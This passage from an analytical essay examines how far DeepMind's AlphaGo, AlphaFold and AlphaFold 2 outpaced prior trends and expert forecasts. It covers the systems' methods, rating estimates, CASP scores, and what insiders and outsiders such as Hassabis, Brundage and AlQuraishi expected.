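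Matthews had no obvious reason to invent any of this, and he had probably paid attention to the part about Go because he had taught Hassabis the game at Cambridge. But the forecast survives only as one listener's paraphrase, with no probability attached. People have also had more reason to look for it because it came true, and similar forecasts that turned out wrong are less likely to be found.

By Matthews's account, DeepMind's program in February 2015 was weaker than the best public programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, which had reached 6 dan on KGS, even allowing for differences between the British and KGS ranks. Lee Sedol was at least six stones stronger than a 3 dan player. At the public programs' trend of one stone a year, a 3 dan program would reach his level in 2021 or later. Hassabis's date required progress at least three times as fast.

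DeepMind's program improved by more than that. By the rule of thumb for professional ranks, Fan Hui's 2 dan equals about amateur 6⅔ dan, so the program gained nearly four stones or more in the eight months to October. Hassabis cannot have been extrapolating from the public trend. He had presumably seen how fast his own team was progressing. An outsider who was told the program's exact strength that day, but not how fast it was improving, might have become more sceptical.

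### How AlphaGo worked

The 2014 network became AlphaGo's first component. Silver and colleagues describe three stages of training and a fourth, the search during play.

The first is a **policy network**, which gives each legal move *a* in a position *s* a probability *p*(*a*|*s*). DeepMind trained it on human games from KGS for about three weeks, using 50 graphics chips, and it reached 57 per cent accuracy. The team also trained a much cruder version that was right only 24 per cent of the time but took 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds.

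In the second stage, **self-play**, a copy of the policy network played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself in one day. After each game, the training program made the winner's moves slightly more likely and the loser's slightly less likely. This trained the copy to win rather than to imitate people, and it beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games.

These games made the third part possible, a **value network** that estimates who will win from a given position, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Hsu had tried to make up for the lack of such an evaluation with more computing power, and the Monte Carlo programs had not needed one. The team first tried to train the network on human games, but successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the games. Its average squared error was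 0.19 on positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each. The error was now 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, close enough to show that the network was no longer memorising.

The last part is a **tree search** that puts the networks together during a game. AlphaGo runs many simulations from the current position. In each one, it moves down the tree of possible continuations by choosing the move with the highest value of

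$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here *Q* is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, *P* is the policy network's probability for it, and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it. A move that looks natural to the policy network gets an early bonus, which shrinks with each visit, so the move has to justify further attention by its results. On reaching a new position, AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways and averages them:

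$$V = (1-\lambda)\,v + \lambda z, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

The value network supplies *v*, and the crude, fast policy supplies *z* by playing the game out to the end, where *z* is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the value network gives 0.4 and the playout ends in a win, the position is worth 0.7. The search includes this figure in the average for each move that led there. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most.

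Even people who knew the method well were surprised that the search worked better with the policy network that imitated humans than with the stronger one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because humans choose from a wider range of promising moves, which gives the search more to explore.

### How the team measured its strength

In its internal tournaments DeepMind also played versions of AlphaGo against each other, and the resulting ratings show what each part contributed.

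| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo on many machines | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo on one machine | 2,890 |
| The same without the value network | 2,416 |
| The same without playouts | 2,177 |
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 |
| Zen | 1,888 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Search and playouts, no neural networks | 1,457 |

Without its neural networks, AlphaGo was an ordinary Monte Carlo program weaker than Crazy Stone, but with them it was rated 961 points above Crazy Stone. The self-play network, choosing moves without any search, won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a program ranked 2 dan on KGS. At 230 points per grade, that win rate puts the network a little over 3 dan. This is the level Hassabis reportedly gave in Cambridge, although Matthews did not record whether the machine Hassabis described searched ahead.

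These ratings showed which version was best, but they were a much worse guide to how AlphaGo would do against a professional. Two ways of estimating that give very different answers. One is to compare AlphaGo with other programs. Crazy Stone held 6 dan on KGS, and AlphaGo on one machine was rated 961 points higher, which is worth about four grades, so it should have played at around 10 dan. By the rule of thumb used earlier, an ordinary 9 dan professional plays at the level of an amateur 9 dan, so AlphaGo would already have been at Lee's level or above it.

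The other estimate uses AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui. They played ten in October, five formal and five informal with much less time. AlphaGo won all the formal games but lost two of the informal ones. The team added the ten results to its tournament and fixed the scale at Fan's published rating of 2,908. AlphaGo on many machines came out 232 points above him, which corresponds to a 79 per cent chance of winning each game, almost exactly matching its eight wins in ten. The version on one machine came out level with Fan, at an amateur rank of between 6 and 7 dan, more than three grades below the first estimate.

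Some of this difference probably comes from the programs. The version of Crazy Stone that earned its rank on KGS may not have been the one in the tournament, and a program that easily beats one type of program may not do as well against people. Ten games is also a very small sample. But the Fan Hui estimate is the one that DeepMind published, and it implied that AlphaGo would probably lose a match with Lee, whom Brundage put at roughly 3,500. A player 360 points behind has an 11 per cent chance of winning each game and about a 1 per cent chance of winning at least three out of five.

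The numbers supported the experts who read the paper in January and expected Lee to win, provided AlphaGo hadn't changed since October. DeepMind could test for changes by playing each new version against the October one, and after the match it also had help from Fan Hui, whom it had hired. But a new version may beat an old one partly by exploiting its habits, and all the versions may share the same blind spot.

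### From the closed match to the announcement

AlphaGo played Fan Hui at DeepMind's London office from 5 to 9 October 2015. Twelve days after the last game, Hassabis gave an interview to Dario De Toffoli, an old friend from games tournaments. *Transcript of Demis Hassabis Interview with Dario De Toffoli* (De Toffoli, 2015) records that the two were going through their favourite games when De Toffoli said there might be a surprise about Go. "Yes, we will," Hassabis answered. "I think in a few months there will be quite a big surprise." Some minutes later Hassabis asked how De Toffoli was going to use the recording.

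Hassabis was describing something that had already happened, though people sometimes treat his remark as a prediction. Only the paper's publication date was uncertain. In November the American Go Association passed on a report from the magazine re/code that Hassabis had hinted his team had "cracked go". According to the report, he was speaking to the Royal Society and added that he could not talk about it yet. The question and answer are so similar to those in De Toffoli's interview that the report may be a garbled account of it.

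A Go programmer who combined the hint with the 2014 paper could have guessed most of the news two months early, but had no way to know that a professional had already lost 5–0. The "surprise" might have been a win on a small board or with a handicap.

DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016, 110 days after the last game. Google's *AlphaGo*, published the same day, refers to a "closed-doors match last October". DeepMind submitted its paper to Nature 33 days after the last game, the journal accepted it 55 days later, and publication took another 22 days. DeepMind chose to wait for the journal instead of announcing the win at once, but the dates don't suggest that anyone held the result back for much longer than it takes to publish in a leading journal. The public then had six weeks' notice of the match in Seoul.

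The same paper helped establish the idea that AlphaGo came a decade early. In the main text, Silver and colleagues support this claim with three references, from 2000, 2002 and 2014. The 2014 reference is the Wired article in which Coulom said "maybe ten years". The other two were 15 and 13 years old when Fan Hui lost. Any forecast in them of "at least a decade" would have been correct, so they are poor evidence that AlphaGo was early.

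### What the public trend left out

AlphaGo was two to three years ahead of the public programs at the old rate of progress. Just before the Seoul match, Brundage argued that anyone judging this lead should first adjust for the hardware, data and effort DeepMind had used.

His strongest argument is about hardware. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. He could find no rival program running on more than about 36 processors, and Facebook's was the only one he knew of that definitely used graphics chips. DeepMind had also tested the same AlphaGo software on different amounts of hardware. It rated around 2,200 with 48 processors and one graphics chip, the smallest setup, and well over 3,000 on the largest. A grade is 230 points, so the difference is about four grades, or four years of progress at the old rate. The public record tracked programs on small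 machines, so a forecaster who extended it had no way to foresee this gain.

Brundage also said that the smallest AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, which understates the difference. A player with its lead of about 270 rating points would win more than four games in five, and the small AlphaGo had two seconds a move while the others had five. The effects of hardware and method are also hard to separate. Graphics chips helped because AlphaGo had neural networks to run on them, so a rival who had bought 280 of the chips in 2013 would have had little use for them. Without its networks, AlphaGo fell behind Crazy Stone.

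The argument from data is weaker, because the human games AlphaGo learned from gave DeepMind no advantage over outsiders. Brundage wondered how much those games contributed, but they came from the KGS server, and Clark and Storkey had used games from the same server, as had Facebook. DeepMind did have an advantage in the 30 million self-play games, since few groups had the computing power to generate them.

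Brundage counted 15 to 20 people on the AlphaGo team. Silver and Huang had both worked on computer Go for years. AlphaGo looked more like Deep Blue than like its own competitors in the effort behind it. After the first game in Seoul, Hassabis told an interviewer that training AlphaGo and playing its many versions against each other took so much hardware that DeepMind could not have done it as quickly without Google.

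Go is therefore a good example of a catch-up jump, the fast progress that happens when stronger methods or more resources reach a field where AI had lagged. Brundage added that if DeepMind had started the project 10 or 20 years later, with the same ideas but newer hardware, the program might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step.

Facebook's work shows how much outsiders could see without any of this. Tian and Zhu (2015), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, trained a 12-layer network for about two weeks on four graphics chips to predict the next three moves instead of one. This barely raised its accuracy, to 57 per cent, but made it play much better. Without search, their best network won 73 per cent of its games against Pachi at 100,000 simulations a move, where Maddison's had won 11 per cent a year earlier. DeepMind's self-play network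 won 85 per cent in a similar test. The versions of Pachi differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that two people working in public were only about half a grade behind DeepMind at playing without search.

They also put their programs on KGS, where anyone could play them. The first version went up on 31 August 2015, five weeks before the Fan Hui match, and settled at around 1 dan. The best version without search held 3 dan. A version with search, running on 44 graphics chips, held 5 dan and had beaten Zen once. A larger version came third in the KGS tournament of January 2016. According to Tian and Zhu, it would have won the tournament if a bug in its clock management had not made it lose to Zen from a winning position. Zen also gained strength from neural networks that month.

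By the end of 2015, the public record showed a working method that was improving quickly, and two independent teams were adding it to their programs. The record did not include the value network, which added 474 points, about two grades, in DeepMind's tests on one machine. Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed such an evaluation to be intractable in Go. Facebook's researchers had no equivalent, and the 2014 papers gave no sign that DeepMind would soon have one.

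### How sure DeepMind was before Seoul

DeepMind challenged one of the best players in the world to a public match, which is some evidence that it was confident. Brundage took Hassabis's confident manner seriously because Hassabis could see how the current AlphaGo performed against the October version.

Hassabis's stated odds were more modest. On the morning after the first game, he told Sam Byford of The Verge, "We were telling people that we thought the match was 50-50" (*DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*). He was recalling an earlier forecast, but a very recent one, and four games were still to come. Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation had given the same odds from outside DeepMind, so this evidence suggests that the company's private tests had not led it to a bolder forecast than hers.

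There is some reason to doubt the 50–50 estimate. Hassabis said it was probably still right just after AlphaGo had won the first game, but if two players are evenly matched, the winner of the first game of five has a 69 per cent chance of winning the match. He may have meant the chance in each game, or he may have been polite to an opponent who had to play again that afternoon. A company that has staged a match also has little to gain from announcing that it expects to win easily. The public estimate is best read as a lower limit on how likely the team thought a win was.

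The interview does contain signs of uncertainty. Hassabis began to say that the program was further along than they had expected, then corrected himself to say that it was as far along as they had hoped. He and his colleagues had built and tested AlphaGo but still could not predict how it would play, and they were "pretty shocked" when it invaded deep into Lee's territory on the left side of the board.

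AlphaGo won the next two games, and with them the match, before Lee won the fourth. If AlphaGo had had a 99 per cent chance of winning each game, its chance of losing any of the five would have been only 5 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance per game, 4–1 would have been the most likely score. The result fits a team that had good reason to expect a win but could not have been sure of one. AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game should not have been a complete surprise either, because Fan Hui, a much weaker player than Lee, had beaten the October version twice in games with short time limits.

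Hassabis's foresight about Go did not extend to AI as a whole. In October 2015, after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, he told De Toffoli that the "full thing" in AI was "many decades away". In *From games to biology and beyond*, published ten years after the Seoul match, Hassabis (2026) describes the goal of artificial general intelligence as "on the horizon". His Go forecast covered one project over about a year, and he had seen its internal results, but he had no such results for the larger question.

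In the 2026 essay, Hassabis also remembers being more certain than he sounded at the time. He repeats that AlphaGo arrived "a decade before many experts thought possible" and writes that he knew, the moment AlphaGo won in Seoul, that the technology was ready for scientific breakthroughs. When he spoke to Byford that week, he did not mention proteins. He said he was excited about using AI in science and wanted to see research assistants that could find structure in large amounts of data, and he thought it would be "cool if one day" an AI helped to find a new particle.

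## The first AlphaFold in 2018 and how far it exceeded the trend

In 2018, two years after the match in Seoul, DeepMind entered CASP, the blind test of protein structure prediction, for the first time. Its program, AlphaFold, came first among 98 groups on the hardest targets in that round, CASP13. Go forecasters had to piece their trend together from server ranks and handicap games, but CASP's assessors had scored the best protein methods every two years since 1994, so an outsider could compare AlphaFold with a published record.

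### Ten flat years and two good rounds

For a long time, forecasters had little progress at CASP to extrapolate. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said "random" was a good word for the early entries (Saplakoglu 2024, *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It*). In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, Mohammed AlQuraishi plotted the best groups' scores on free modelling targets, the hardest kind. The curve is almost flat for about ten years before CASP10 in 2012. The review *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes slow improvement from the mid-1990s to 2016, mostly on moderately difficult proteins, while the hardest remained intractable.

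The advance that ended the flat period came from co-evolution. Residues that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together. For example, if one residue becomes larger, the protein may keep its shape only if the neighbouring residue becomes smaller. Researchers align many related sequences, often 100,000 to a million, and look for pairs of positions that change together. The residues in such a pair are probably close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain.

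This idea was decades old, but early attempts at it failed because too few sequences were known and the statistics were too simple to tell direct contacts from indirect links. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also seem to change together, though they may not touch. Saplakoglu reports that until the early 2010s, only 20 to 24 per cent of predicted contacts were correct. Better statistics and then neural networks raised this to 47 per cent by 2016 and 70 per cent by 2018.

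Structure predictions improved later than contact predictions. At CASP11, in 2014, David Baker's program Rosetta used co-evolution to produce two structures so accurate that one assessor thought Baker might have solved the problem. But the average score on free modelling targets barely rose, because most of those proteins had too few known relatives for the method to work. The large gain came at CASP12, in 2016. Anyone who followed only the average would have missed the early sign that co-evolution worked given enough data.

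### Xu's contact maps and distances

Jinbo Xu, a computer scientist at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, found a much better way to read the co-evolution signal. In 2016 he began to treat the table of all residue pairs as an image in which each pair is a pixel. Earlier machine-learning methods had cut the table into small squares and judged each pair separately. Xu's deep convolutional network, similar to the ones used for Go, used the whole table to predict whether each pair touched. This helps because contacts form patterns. For example, two strands lying side by side produce a line of contacts, so a predicted contact with no others near it is more likely to be an error.

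Xu explained in his CASP13 talk, *Distance-based Protein Folding Powered by Deep Learning*, why this had made little difference to the 2016 results. His method was not fully implemented in time, although it still ranked first at predicting contacts, and most other groups used weaker kinds of network. From October 2016 it also did well in CAMEO, a continuously running public test. By CASP13 most groups had adopted similar networks.

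Xu then replaced contacts with distances. A contact prediction indicates only whether two residues lie within about 8 ångströms of each other, but his new network gave probabilities for 25 distance ranges, most of them half an ångström wide. He tried both versions on 37 hard targets from CASP12, the 2016 round. His program found the correct fold for 10 targets using contacts and 21 using distances. The best entries in 2016 had found 11. Xu's test was not blind, since the structures were known by then, but his contact version had the same advantage and did no better than the best 2016 entries.

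He published these ideas in a preprint a few weeks before the CASP13 results came out. Teams had already submitted their predictions, so nobody could use the preprint to improve an entry, but it gave outsiders a reason to expect a strong round.

### How AlphaFold used the distances

AlphaFold also predicted distances, and AlQuraishi thought the two groups had arrived at the idea independently. *Deep Learning distance, torsion and score predictions for de novo structure modelling*, a set of slides by Evans, Jumper and colleagues, describes a network with 220 blocks of layers and 21 million adjustable weights. For each pair of residues, the network initially gave a probability for each of 40 distance ranges between 2 and 22 ångströms.

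Xu had reduced each set of probabilities to an upper and a lower limit, then used existing software to find a structure that fitted the limits. DeepMind kept all the probabilities. Senior, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning*, combined them into a single number, called a potential, which is low when a structure agrees with the predictions. In simplified form it is

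$$V = -\sum_{i,j}\left[\ln P(d_{ij}\mid \text{sequences}) - \ln P(d_{ij}\mid \text{length})\right] + V_{\text{angles}} + V_{\text{clashes}}$$

Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between residues *i* and *j* in the candidate structure. The first probability comes from the main network. The second comes from a smaller network that is not given the sequence, and it corrects for distances that are common in any protein of that length. The last two terms penalise unlikely chain angles and overlapping atoms.

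Suppose the main network puts the probability that two residues are about 6 ångströms apart at 0.20, and the small network puts it at 0.02. At that distance, the pair adds −ln(0.20/0.02), or about −2.3, to *V*. If the probabilities at 15 ångströms are 0.01 and 0.04, the pair adds about +1.4 there. Moving the residues from 15 to 6 ångströms apart therefore lowers the pair's contribution by about 3.7, and *V* falls unless the contributions of other pairs rise by at least as much.

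DeepMind fitted a smooth curve through each pair's values, so that *V* has a slope everywhere and a program can lower it by gradient descent. At each step, the program calculates how *V* would change if it turned each angle in the chain slightly, then turns all the angles a little in the direction that lowers *V*. The structure settles after a few hundred steps. The program then starts again from altered versions of its best structures and finally keeps the structure with the lowest *V*.

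Most earlier programs used fragment assembly instead. They swapped short pieces of the chain in and out thousands of times, partly at random, and mostly kept the changes that improved the score. Following the slope is faster but can leave a program stuck in a small dip, far from the best structure. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* explains that accurate predicted distances smooth out many of these dips.

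### A discovery halfway through the test

When CASP13 began, DeepMind's researchers did not know that gradient descent would be enough. They had built an elaborate fragment-assembly system, with one neural network to generate the fragments and another to score the results. The slides for Evans, Jumper and colleagues' main talk, *De novo protein folding using statistical potentials from deep learning*, list under "What went wrong" that repeated gradient descent "was found to work midway through CASP".

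AlQuraishi wrote that the team essentially switched to the simple method at that point. The team's CASP abstract, *De novo structure prediction with deep-learning based scoring* (Evans, Jumper and colleagues), describes a more gradual change, in which they began with two versions of fragment assembly, replaced one with gradient descent from target T0975 on, and kept running the other.

The discovery also raised AlphaFold's score less than the story suggests. Senior, Evans and colleagues (2019) found in *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* that gradient descent performed about as well as the more computationally intensive search, so AlphaFold would probably have won without the discovery. But the team entered the test without knowing which parts of their system they needed, so they could hardly have predicted the result precisely.

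### The 1.8-times estimate

AlQuraishi estimated AlphaFold's lead within weeks of the result. Using GDT_TS, CASP's 0 to 100 accuracy score, he calculated how much the leading group's average on free modelling targets rose per round from CASP10 to CASP12. In 2018 the runner-up, a server from Yang Zhang's group, improved by almost exactly that amount. AlphaFold's gain was about 1.8 times as large.

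AlphaFold was therefore about 0.8 of a round ahead of the trend, or a little over a year and a half, since rounds are two years apart. If the academic groups had continued at their recent rate, they would have reached AlphaFold's level in about the middle of 2020, in time for the next round. AlphaGo was two to three years ahead of the public Go programs.

AlQuraishi told readers to take his baseline "with a mountainful of salt". It averages only two gains. He also wrote that the gain from CASP11 (2014) to CASP12 (2016) was about as large as the one DeepMind achieved. If so, it was also about 1.8 times the average, and the gain from CASP10 to CASP11 was only about 0.2 times the average. A forecaster who expected a repeat of the 2016 gain would have predicted AlphaFold's score almost exactly, while one who expected a repeat of the 2014 gain would have been far too low. A forecaster who extrapolated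 from the ten flat years before CASP10 would have expected almost no gain.

He was also concerned that the free modelling targets differ from round to round. An easier set would raise everyone's average even if the methods hadn't improved, although the difficulty had supposedly been stable in recent rounds. Changes in difficulty affect the 1.8 figure more than AlphaFold's lead over Zhang's server, because both groups predicted the same proteins in 2018. Converting that lead into years still depends on the baseline.

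Part of the field's progress also came from new data. AlQuraishi noticed that co-evolution methods had improved since 2016 even when nobody had changed them, apparently because the databases contained more sequences. DeepMind measured a gain of roughly 4 per cent in its contact predictions when it replaced data from before CASP12 with the latest data. Such progress is easier to forecast than a new idea because anyone can see the databases growing.

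AlphaFold was also clearly ahead on other measures. Senior and colleagues counted predicted structures with a TM score of at least 0.7. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the overall shape matches the real structure. AlphaFold reached 0.7 for 24 of 43 free modelling domains (separately folding parts of proteins), and the next best method did so for 14. Saplakoglu writes that AlphaFold was about 2.5 times better than the next team but does not name the measure. The ratio of these two counts is only 1.7.

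AlphaFold's average GDT_TS over the same domains was 61.4, so a typical model had the right fold but was well short of experimental accuracy. Zhang's group placed first on targets with a usable template.

### Ideas, engineering and Xu's replies

AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold's improvement came from its simple ideas and half from the engineering of its distance network. The ideas were to predict distances, keep the full probabilities, and correct them with the small reference network. The engineering included much deeper networks than others had used and techniques for handling long proteins. He expected that, if he was right, academic groups would improve quickly because they could copy the ideas.

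He also explained how the leading groups had each built part of a better system.

| Group | What it predicted | How it built the structure |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Contacts | An elaborate folding program, with templates where available |
| Xu | Distances, reduced to limits | Simple software that fits the limits |
| DeepMind | Full probabilities for distances | Gradient descent on a smooth potential |

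Zhang had the better folding program and Xu had the better predictions, but they worked separately and largely in secret. AlQuraishi thought the two groups together knew enough to build a system that might have rivalled AlphaFold. He blamed CASP's two-year cycle, because groups guarded their discoveries until the results were out, while DeepMind's researchers could share theirs with each other at any time. He wrote that without AlphaFold, researchers might not have combined the two advances until CASP14, which is close to the delay his trend line implies.

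Xu replied in the comments, and AlQuraishi added a note to his post recommending that people read them. The post had said that Xu's program threw away all but the most likely distance. In the peer-reviewed version, published the following May, AlQuraishi explained that the program used the average and the spread of the predictions to set the limits. He also acknowledged that the idea of a potential made for one particular protein was not new, and cited a 2012 paper by Feng Zhao and Xu. That paper, which Xu had pointed to in his CASP13 talk, used a neural network to predict distance probabilities and derived a potential from them, six years before AlphaFold.

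Later evidence casts some doubt on the half-and-half split. To compare AlphaFold with contact predictors, DeepMind added up AlphaFold's probabilities for distances below 8 ångströms. On the 31 hardest domains, with one long-range contact predicted for every two residues, 57.9 per cent of AlphaFold's strongest predictions were right, compared with 57.8 per cent for Xu's server. If DeepMind's better engineering had produced a much better network, AlphaFold should have scored clearly higher. But the test ignores accuracy beyond 8 ångströms, where AlphaFold may still have had an advantage.

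One of the ideas, the reference correction, also contributed less than AlQuraishi thought. He had been surprised by how much it seemed to help, and DeepMind had said in its slides that it mattered. When Senior and colleagues removed it in a later test, accuracy fell only slightly, whereas removing the distance predictions reduced the average TM score from about 0.64 to 0.27. They could merge the distance ranges down to six before accuracy suffered, so knowing roughly how far apart residues were seems to have mattered much more than knowing it precisely.

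On this evidence, much of AlphaFold's lead over Xu came from what DeepMind did with the distances after predicting them. That was a good idea, but AlQuraishi thought the team found it only because they could try and discard many other ideas. He also wrote that academic groups had few professional software engineers. In that respect, AlphaFold resembles the catch-up jump in Go. But protein prediction was already an active field. AlQuraishi estimated that it had dozens of academic groups and perhaps a few hundred researchers, while DeepMind's team had about ten.

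### What surprised the academics

AlQuraishi was bewildered, as were the colleagues who asked what had just happened. Their surprise at AlphaFold's score is hard to separate from their surprise that DeepMind had produced it.

DeepMind had kept its project secret. John Jumper, who later led the AlphaFold team, heard a rumour about it in 2017 and applied for a job. He told Saplakoglu that whenever he mentioned protein folding in an interview, the interviewers changed the subject. Few academics could have predicted that DeepMind would enter, however well they understood the trend in scores.

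AlQuraishi was sure that an academic group making the same advance would not have made the same headlines, since the equally large advance of 2016 had produced few or none. He described "existential angst" among his colleagues, who feared that companies would now do the best research and leave academics the less important work. He joked that people who had bet their careers on making crystallographers obsolete were now worried about becoming obsolete themselves. ALS-ENABLE, a group in Berkeley that helps biologists measure structures with X-rays, also joked in its *Report from CASP13* that it hoped its equipment would not "go out of business any time soon".

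The method surprised researchers in the field less than the result did. AlQuraishi recalled that many people first feared DeepMind had found some brilliant insight, then felt relieved that its ideas were close to what the field was already thinking. Some then belittled the result and credited it to the company's money. *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction*, a rival group's paper on its own CASP13 entry, concluded that deep learning and distance prediction were the way forward.

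AlQuraishi wrote that there had even been a "buzz among some of us" that Xu would win. These people had picked the wrong group, but the winner did use the method they had backed, distance prediction. Xu's best server found the correct fold for 17 of 32 free modelling targets, and its average score was slightly below those of two servers from Zhang's group. AlQuraishi reported the buzz only after the results were out, though within weeks, and Xu's preprint shows that there was good reason for the buzz.

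Nobody seems to have surveyed the participants beforehand, so much of what is known about the academic reaction comes from AlQuraishi. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he wrote that his 2018 post had made him a spokesman for a field he had no right to represent. He was also a competitor whose own method had done poorly, which may have affected his account of the mood but not his measurements of the scores.

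### What DeepMind expected before it entered

DeepMind's researchers later said they had been nervous about competing. Saplakoglu reports that they considered entering anonymously to avoid the risk of humiliation. David Jones, a University College London professor who advised the team, compared the test to Formula One, where a team may believe its car is the fastest but has not seen its rivals' cars. He added that a failure would have looked bad for a multibillion-dollar company.

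Jones was speaking six years later, but his recollection is more believable than most because it does not make the winners look far-sighted. It also describes a real limit on what insiders could know. They could test AlphaFold on targets from earlier rounds and compare it with the past winners, but they could not see how much Zhang, Xu and Baker had improved since 2016. Researchers in those groups did not know how good AlphaFold was either.

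DeepMind learned its result earlier than most of its competitors. A few months before the December meeting, CASP's organisers suggested to Jones that the team attend because AlphaFold had done very well. AlQuraishi saw the raw results two days before the meeting.

Jumper's Nobel lecture slides, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, describe a test from about October 2018 whose result nobody outside the team could see at the time. The team fed AlphaFold's predicted distances into a new network that produced the structure directly, without gradient descent. The new network scored about 2 GDT points below AlphaFold, which Jumper says strongly suggested that a network could learn the whole task. Two months later, AlQuraishi warned that people might be leaving CASP13 too optimistic, because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event.

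## AlphaFold 2 in 2020: the forecasts it beat and what its developers expected

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median GDT_TS of 92.4 at CASP14 in 2020. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes it as entirely different from the 2018 winner. AlQuraishi had published a forecast two years earlier, and after the result he described other expectations that he had never written down. Together, these show how far off one well-informed outsider was.

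### Scoring AlQuraishi's forecasts

In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi wrote that the average score on free modelling targets might reach about 85 by 2022 if the trend, including AlphaFold's jump, continued. The closest published result is a line that Kryshtafovych and colleagues fitted to the best models of 2020, which falls from about 95 for the easiest targets to about 85 for the hardest. The hardest targets therefore reached his figure in 2020, one round and two years early.

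The first AlphaFold had averaged 61.4 on such targets, so reaching 85 by 2022 required a gain of about 12 points a round. The actual gain was about 24 points in one round, twice that rate. This comparison is rough because the fitted line describes the best model from any group, though AlphaFold 2 produced nearly all of the best models.

However, AlQuraishi had not endorsed the trend. He thought it would continue only with new conceptual breakthroughs, and pointed out that laboratories were not producing new protein structures at an increasing rate. The two-year error is therefore the trend line's, and his own may have been larger. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* he recalled the forecast less precisely, as a median between 70 and 90 in 2022, and added expectations he had not published before.

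| Expectation | On record before the result? | What happened | Size of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of about 85 on the hardest targets in 2022, if the trend held | Yes, in December 2018 | About 85 in 2020 | 2 years |
| Scores above 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s | No | Median of 92.4 in 2020 | 7 to 9 years |
| Median error of 4 ångströms by 2022 | No | 1.6 ångströms in 2020 | Less than half the error, 2 years sooner |
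| Median of about 80 in 2020, guessed after he heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved | No | Median of 92.4 in 2020 | 12 points |

The last three rows are recollections, but they don't make him look better. When some people on Twitter quoted his 2018 post as a correct prediction, he answered that he "most certainly had not" predicted the result. His 2018 remarks about the stricter score, GDT_HA, also show that he already thought the details were much further off than the overall shape, though nobody can check the late 2020s date.

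If he did expect to wait that long, his forecast was more pessimistic than the trend, which at 12 points a round would have risen from 85 in 2022 to 90 by late 2023. The scale stops at 100, so it was reasonable to expect progress to slow near the top. But that judgement made his recalled date for a score of 90 at least seven years late, compared with about three years for the trend line.

He expected the slowdown because he might have called an error of 1.6 ångströms impossible, he wrote, without physics-based methods such as molecular dynamics, which simulate the forces between atoms. CASP's organisers had made the same assumption. Kryshtafovych and colleagues recall that in 2008 they introduced a separate category for refining models because they believed that methods based on known sequences and structures could not reach atomic accuracy without physics. They concluded in 2021 that the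 assumption seemed to be wrong. No refinement method in 2020 came close to the accuracy that AlphaFold 2 reached directly.

The figures in ångströms are root-mean-square deviations, a kind of average distance between the predicted and measured positions of the alpha carbons, in which large errors count heavily. AlQuraishi reported that half of AlphaFold 2's predictions had a deviation below 1.6 ångströms. In the Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, a doctoral student who used data from the CASP website counted only 36 per cent below 2 ångströms, with a mean of 3.8. A few bad models can explain the high mean but not the low percentage, so the two sets of figures probably cover different things, perhaps separate domains and whole chains. The organisers' conversion, in which a GDT_TS of 90 equals about 1.5 ångströms, supports AlQuraishi's figure.

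His forecast for the median error was about right for every group except DeepMind. He noted that the second-best group in 2020 did about as well as he had expected the leader to do in 2022. His forecast was slightly off for overall shape and far off for detail. According to the student's notes, the assessor Nick Grishin said at the meeting that AlphaFold 2 had got "the details" right where other models had not.

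### The results and how others checked them

AlphaFold 2 had the best model for 88 of 97 targets by AlQuraishi's count, whereas the first AlphaFold had been best on about a third in 2018. Kryshtafovych and colleagues count 96 targets, and another group scored higher on only four. The two counts nearly agree, because AlQuraishi lists only 93 predictions from AlphaFold 2, so other groups beat five of them.

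CASP ranks groups by z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a group's score on a target exceeds the average. AlphaFold 2's z-scores added up to 244.0, and those of the next group, David Baker's, to 90.8. These totals measure only the lead over other groups, but AlphaFold 2's own scores were also high. According to Jumper and colleagues' CASP14 paper, it scored above 70 on 87 of 92 domains and above 90 on 58. On some targets it scored almost 90, while the next best model scored about 20, which is close to random.

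AlQuraishi first suspected that the targets might have been easy, but the assessors compared them with known structures and found that they were the hardest yet. Easy targets would not have explained AlphaFold 2's lead anyway, since every group predicted the same proteins. He also worried that a good median might hide many failures, but he found only five scores below 70. Three were for proteins that form part of a larger complex, information that AlphaFold 2 was not given. The other two were for structures measured by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a method often used for flexible proteins. For one of the NMR structures, the original measurement was at fault. When a group later reanalysed the data, its revised structure matched AlphaFold 2's model with a score of 89.

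Cheating was another possible explanation, and Andrei Lupas's unsolved membrane protein was one test of it. The Oxford student reported two more tests. Henning Tidow's group had spent about two years trying to solve the structure of another membrane protein, and solved it within hours of receiving DeepMind's model. Osnat Herzberg's group found that its structure of a viral protein differed from the model in the shape of one residue, then checked its data and found that the mistake was its own. This is especially good evidence against copying, because a copied answer would have included the error.

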